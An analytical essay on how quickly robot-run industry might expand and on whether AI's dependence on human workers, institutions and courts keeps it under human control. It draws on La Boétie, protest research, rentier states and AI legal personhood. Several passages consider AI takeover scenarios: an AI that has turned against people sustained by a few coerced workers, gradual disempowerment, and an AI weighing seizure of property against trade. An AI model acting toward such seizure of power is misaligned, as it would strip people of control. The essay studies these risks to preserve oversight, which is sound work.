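If robots could build factories and more robots, industry would no longer have to wait for people to grow up and learn a trade. Binder estimates how fast it could then expand from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A simplified version with only one industry shows the main idea. If each dollar of machines and buildings yields *r* dollars of spare output a year, after paying for materials and wear, and the industry reinvests a share *s* of it, the time it takes to double is

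ln 2 / (*s* × *r*)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. If *r* were 0.83, an industry that reinvested everything would double in 10 months, and one that reinvested half would double in 20. Binder's full calculation also gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. The present American economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because there would be nobody to work in extra factories.

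Binder concludes that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive would barely change this. Growth would be slower at first. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Without fossil fuels, the economy's doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

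Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar conclusion in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI first to make human workers more productive by directing them. Robot factories would then take over. With existing physical technology, these factories could copy themselves about once a year, and faster as experience accumulated.

Denain and Rivière looked at what would limit robot production while people still run the factories. Robots need reducers, which are gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. The world makes about 3 million reducers of one important type each year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. New suppliers could raise that limit, but a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

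| Estimate | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Robots become very useful at the end of 2027, and people still run the factories | By the end of 2030, 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5–10 million is plausible |
| Binder | AI can do all the work, using 2017 production methods | Physical output doubles roughly every year once automation is complete |
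| *The Industrial Explosion* | AI does all the thinking and robots do all the physical work | Robot factories copy themselves about once a year, then faster |

The most important objection to the two faster estimates is that they assume robots can do every necessary job, which Lee doubts. They estimate how quickly such robots could multiply, but not when robots will become that capable. Inference Magazine adds that even superintelligent software with perfect simulations couldn't make current robot hardware do everything people can.

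Binder's tables may also hide small but essential inputs. They record spending by whole industries, so a "vitamin part" such as crucible quartz barely shows up in them. Binder is probably right that industry could eventually find substitutes or new supplies. But a delay of a year or two in replacing each of several such inputs would make early growth much slower than his average suggests.

### Bypassing robots

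Cotra's forecast also includes a route that doesn't require human-sized robots. A superintelligent system in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research to create tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely.

Lee doesn't rule out machines taking over that work, but he thinks it might take a new kind of technology and decades of work. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers can build airliners, but they are nowhere near building a bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and can land on a branch. Living bodies can also heal injuries such as a cut finger, while a robot with a broken finger needs a mechanic to repair it.

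A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested breeding something like fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days, and then merging them into large biological robots. The robots would build ordinary mines and factories without depending on global supply chains. Doubling every three days, a gram of such creatures would grow to more than 1,000 tonnes in 90 days.

But fruit flies depend on plants for food, so the food supply would soon limit their growth, just as a shortage of imported parts would limit a factory on the Moon. Living things prove that matter can copy itself without a chip factory, but not that anyone could make them merge, take orders or run an AI model. This route is therefore possible in principle, but the case for it happening within 10 years depends almost entirely on how quickly a superintelligence could invent new technology, and Cotra and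 Lee disagree about that too.

### What would change their minds

Cotra said that over the next two or three years she wants to track how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies are making. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which might fall with experience. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also think progress was slower than she had expected if robots of any kind weren't taking over more of the work of producing chips and power.

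Lee is watching how many humanoids companies make, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He doesn't think they need perfect hands, since people could fit machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people would remain essential.

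Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in early 2026, which looks like the kind of rise Lee meant. But he is looking for humanoids that can take over a growing share of people's jobs, and by Counterpoint Research's figures, only about 4,000 of the robots shipped went to factories and warehouses.

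## Whether needing people keeps AI under their control

Until robots can do all the work behind AI, AI systems will need people. It is tempting to conclude that people can therefore stop them. But plantation owners in the Caribbean depended on enslaved workers for nearly everything and still controlled them for generations. Being needed gives people control only if three further conditions hold:

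1. People can withdraw their work.
2. Enough of them can do so together.
3. Withdrawal costs them less than it costs the system, or they can bear the cost for longer.

On a plantation, the third condition usually failed. When one enslaved person refused to work, the owner lost a little labour, while the person who refused risked a whipping or death.

### Consent and refusal

In the mid-1500s, Étienne de La Boétie wrote an essay on why whole nations obey a single tyrant. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, so he relies on his subjects to spy and use force for him. In his view, they could bring him down without fighting, simply by no longer supporting him.

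La Boétie also explained why this rarely happens. People who grow up under a tyrant think of obedience as normal, and many of them profit from his rule. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, 600 profit under them, and 6,000 profit under those 600. A ruler therefore needs the consent only of the people whose help he depends on, and he can reward them for it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines a similar group forming around AI. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and other people whose living depends on the industry might become "AI-loyalists" who defend it against those it has harmed.

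In a 2011 book, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested how well refusing to cooperate works by comparing 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Most of the campaigns aimed to bring down a government or drive out an occupier. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people and were better at persuading soldiers and officials to stop obeying orders. Chenoweth later noticed that almost no campaign had failed once 3.5% of the population was actively taking part.

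This supports La Boétie, with some reservations. People may be more likely to start a peaceful campaign where they already have a good chance of winning. The success rate also fell to about a third in the 2010s. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 was one of the few campaigns that failed despite passing 3.5%. The monarchy had recruited many of its police abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to support it. The protesters could withdraw their cooperation, but the king relied on guards who had little in common with them. Machines that did the work of police would be an extreme case of such guards.

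### States that live on oil

If rulers treat people well because they need them, rulers with another source of income should treat people worse. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Its government doesn't have to tax its citizens much, so it has less reason to bargain with them, and it can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

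Michael Ross found in 2001 that, among 113 countries, those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. But countries with oil might differ from others in ways he hadn't measured. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for them to become more authoritarian as they came to rely on oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil companies and started to keep most of the profits.

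Oil money probably helps some dictators stay in power, but it doesn't reliably destroy democracy. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. If AI gave governments a similar income, the effect might depend largely on how firmly people already controlled those governments.

A government funded by oil instead of taxes still needs people to produce the oil. In the autumn of 1978, a strike by about 37,000 Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The Shah left the country in January 1979. Huge demonstrations and other strikes also helped bring him down, but the oil workers had influence far out of proportion to their numbers, which were only about 0.1% of the population.

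Doing important work doesn't give people control over an employer who can replace them. In 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike kept much of the traffic moving while the government trained new staff.

### A society run through earpieces

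Cotra and Lee pictured an AI instructing people through earpieces to do the work that robots couldn't. These people would also wear cameras so that the AI could see what they saw, and the AI would make all the important decisions in their society. Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether it would need thousands of these people or tens of millions.

How much power those people had would depend on how many others could replace them. Suppose that the work requires *N* people and that *P* people are able to do it. A refusal causes a shortage only if the share who refuse is greater than

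1 − *N*/*P*

The table applies this to some invented cases, taking 3.5 billion as roughly the size of the world's workforce:

| People needed | People able to do the work | Share who must refuse to cause a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with no special skill | 3.5 billion | More than 99.99997% |
| 50 million, with no special skill | 3.5 billion | More than 98.6% |
| 50 million trained workers | 60 million | More than 16.7% |
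| 1,000 experts | 1,200 | More than 16.7% |

Workers' skill can matter more than their number. A thousand experts with few possible replacements could stop the AI system more easily than 50 million people who only had to follow instructions. If the AI instructed workers through earpieces, their position would be weaker even if it needed as many workers as before, because the knowledge that makes a technician hard to replace would be in the machine.

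The first two rows make replacing workers look too easy, because they rest on the assumption that anyone can get to the work. If the remaining human tasks were as scattered as Lee expects, many small groups would have some of the Iranian oil workers' power.

Cotra thinks it matters greatly whether AI needs a million people or a thousand. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people might be enough to sustain an AI that had turned against everyone else. In her January essay, she also found it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Lee doubts that this stage would look the way she describes. He argues that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could instead use humanoid robots, repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week.

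Lee also doubts that people would accept such a life, and hopes they wouldn't. His doubt is reasonable if everybody knew they were working for an AI that had seized power. But many couriers and drivers already take instructions from an app that chooses their jobs and sets their pay. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) mentions two websites, HireHumans and Rent-A-Human, that let AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Plenty of people might agree to such work if the pay was good and each task looked harmless. Even if 99% of the world's workforce refused, 35 million people would still be willing, which is about the number Lee thinks the system would need.

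### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen as companies and governments replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
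2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If machines replace people, both of these influences weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI may be better at earning those rewards.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it.
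6. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and might even struggle to stay alive.

The second premise is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need people to pay taxes and serve in the military, and they need most people to obey the law voluntarily, because no police force could watch everybody. According to Kulveit and colleagues, these needs gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

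Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A long general strike would soon bankrupt it. If the share fell to 5% because AI companies paid nearly all the tax, the government could ignore the strike, but it would have to take it very seriously if those companies threatened to move abroad.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI to give everybody an income, would make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They would have money only as long as the government chose to pay it.

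People might not notice the change, because they could be getting richer. If their income doubled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, their share of it would fall to a fiftieth of its previous level. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, making food and housing too expensive even though most other things were cheap.

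The second premise is probably too strong as a general account of why societies look after people. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, whose work they mostly don't need. But pensioners can vote, and they have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. A society that needed nobody's work would not depend on workers with such ties to everyone else, so pensioners' comfort today is limited evidence of how it would treat people.

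### Criticisms and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could pass to a small number of business owners, executives and officials once other people's work had lost its value. But it finds little argument in the original paper that these few would lose power too, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their operators didn't intend. If the systems did what they were told, the heads of governments and AI companies could use them to stay in charge.

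The paper's best answer to this is competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect leaders who insist on human decisions to lose out to rivals who don't, and they expect AI's work to become too fast and complicated for anyone to supervise. This explains why leaders would delegate daily decisions but doesn't fully explain why they would give up the power to reverse them. Shareholders, for example, leave nearly everything to managers but can still replace them. The argument therefore shows more clearly how most people could lose power than how everyone could, though the difference might not matter much to someone outside the small ruling group.

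Jedlička objects that the paper describes many processes that speed up the loss of influence and none that slow it down. He thinks people would notice what was happening, organise and fight back, so a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. He cites the Luddites (English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12) and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for instance, may be better placed to protect workers because of its tradition of regulation and social security.

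Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, but thought AI might let a government predict unrest and stop it early. They also expected companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

Jedlička is right that people would resist, but his examples don't show that they would win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Hollywood's writers, whom he also mentions, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and did win limits on how studios could use AI. The studios still needed them to write scripts, which supports the view that people's power comes partly from being needed. It also suggests that workers should negotiate protections while employers still need their work.

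### Institutions that no longer need people

Institutions normally outlast their members because new people take over their offices, but AI could fill those offices instead.

A haulage company with 500 employees could buy driverless lorries, then let AI handle its bookings, accounts and legal work. Later, AI agents could replace the managers, and the directors could approve whatever the agents recommend. The company would still have its name, lorries, bank account and contracts. Like any group agent, it could also keep to commitments that none of its original staff would recognise. It would still need customers and suppliers, but these could be other companies run the same way.

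In Britain and in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a company must currently have at least one human director, but that person could sign documents without reading them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow a company with no people in it. Somebody would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that made it follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Critics reply that many states dissolve a company after a set period without members, often 90 days.

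The AI in the haulage company would depend on institutions. It couldn't buy fuel without the bank account, and its warehouse lease would be worthless if no court would enforce it. Even its money would mostly be a bank's promise to pay, useful only because other people and companies accept it. AI could therefore depend completely on institutions that no longer needed most people.

This kind of dependence does offer a way to stop an AI system. A court can freeze a company's bank account or order the company to close, which may be much easier than organising thousands of workers. But this power protects everyone else only while judges and officials are willing and able to use it.

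AI is beginning to enter their work too. Kolt notes that a Brazilian city used it to draft a law in 2023 and that some American judges use it for research and drafting opinions. He warns that an AI system that helped write or enforce the rules for AI could make them more lenient. He also worries that AI could detect and punish every small offence. This would end civil disobedience, in which people deliberately break a law they consider unjust. People who couldn't disobey could hardly withdraw their consent in the way La Boétie recommended.

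### What an AI can own or sign

A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. People are legal persons, as are companies. New Zealand has given the same status to a river, for which human guardians act. AI systems don't have it, so most of what they do legally counts as somebody else's action:

| Action | Can an AI system do it today? |
|---|---|
| Own a house, shares or a bank account | No. A person or an organisation has to own them. |
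| Spend money | Yes, if somebody gives it access to an account, but the money isn't its own. |
| Agree to a contract | Yes, on behalf of a person or company, which then has to keep to it. |
| Take someone to court | No. The person or company it works for has to bring the case. |
| Pay compensation for harm | No. It has no property to pay with, so the victim has to claim from a person or company. |

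In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) explains that American law on electronic transactions recognises contracts made by software but treats the software as an extension of its user, so its mistakes count as the user's. An AI agent can therefore do a great deal of business without becoming a legal person.

These rules limit what an AI can do openly, but they don't determine who makes the decisions. A person might legally own a business and follow an AI's advice on every question. An agent that holds the only copy of the password to a cryptocurrency account can decide where the money goes, no matter who legally owns it.

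Chesterman thinks most countries could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to or should at present. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which owns nothing. He rejects the comparison with companies because companies consist of people, and courts can ultimately trace a company's decisions to them. The haulage company shows that this difference could shrink. An AI that took over a company's decisions would get most of the practical benefits of legal personality through the company.

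Chesterman sets out four policy options for governments. They could reserve legal personality for people and their organisations, as Idaho and Utah have done by denying it to AI. They could ban self-aware or self-copying machines. They could let AI act for people in limited areas such as trading, but never in its own name. Or they could agree on an international charter, so that no country changed AI's status on its own.

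Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work Kolt discusses, want to give AI systems some rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts. They argue that this would make people safer. An AI that can't own anything or enforce a promise has little to lose by attacking people, and people who fear an attack have a reason to shut it down first. If both sides could trade, each would have a reason to keep the peace. For example, if an AI could either seize $100 billion of people's property or earn $15 billion a year by trading with them, it would have gained more from trade after seven years.

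This argument uses dependence well, because the AI would lose its income if the people or the courts disappeared. But it works only while people have something worth buying. If machines could make everything more cheaply, the $15 billion might shrink to almost nothing, leaving little reason for peace.

Kolt accepts that the proposal is practical but thinks it could backfire. Legal recognition helped companies become powerful enough to shape the law in their interests, and AI systems with property and the right to form organisations might do the same. He calls this danger "legal disempowerment", in which people gradually lose their influence over the law and their ability to understand it.

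### When people need AI

The third condition concerns how much withdrawal would harm each side, which depends on how much people rely on AI as well as how much AI relies on them. People could safely switch off a chatbot that helps them write birthday cards, but switching off a system that runs the electricity grid might do more immediate harm than leaving it on.

A dispute with the data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly did more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Losing ChatGPT therefore did programmers little harm, but it was only a few months old, and some of them probably found ways around the block.

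Society depends much more heavily on older software than on AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights because staff couldn't run the airline without the affected computers, and it estimated its losses at $500 million. If AI systems took over similar work, a government that wanted to switch them off would have to accept this kind of disruption, perhaps in many industries at once.

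Doing without AI can also get harder as people lose practice. A study published in 2025 followed doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. The study didn't assign patients at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But if the effect is real, a few months of using AI made the doctors worse at working without it.

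Delegating work to AI doesn't have to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital that used AI to plan operations would have all three if its managers could overrule the system, enough staff still knew how to plan operations themselves, and the contract let the hospital leave. Without the trained staff, the managers would still have the right to switch the system off but would be very reluctant to do so.

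Regular practice helps people stay able to work without AI. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand regularly, because it found that constant use of the autopilot could weaken their skills. A hospital or a grid operator could likewise work without AI for a day every few months, which would also show managers what their organization could no longer do without it.

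People also have more control over AI if they can switch it off without cutting off everything else. Grid workers who caused a general blackout would cut power to their own homes as well as to the data centres. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, such as data centres, to have equipment that lets grid operators disconnect them in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, but the equipment would also make stopping the computers much less disruptive, provided that hospitals and water companies weren't relying on them at the time.

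Jedlička warns that early decisions about AI could become hard to reverse, as happened with the width of railway tracks. Such decisions can sometimes be reversed quickly, given enough preparation. Over two days in 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of track so that their trains could run on northern lines. They had prepared for months and had workers who knew how to do the job. Keeping trained staff and spare equipment ready to reverse decisions about AI would cost money every year, and companies that didn't do so could charge lower prices. Companies therefore probably won't keep enough of either unless governments require all of them to, as they require banks to hold reserves.
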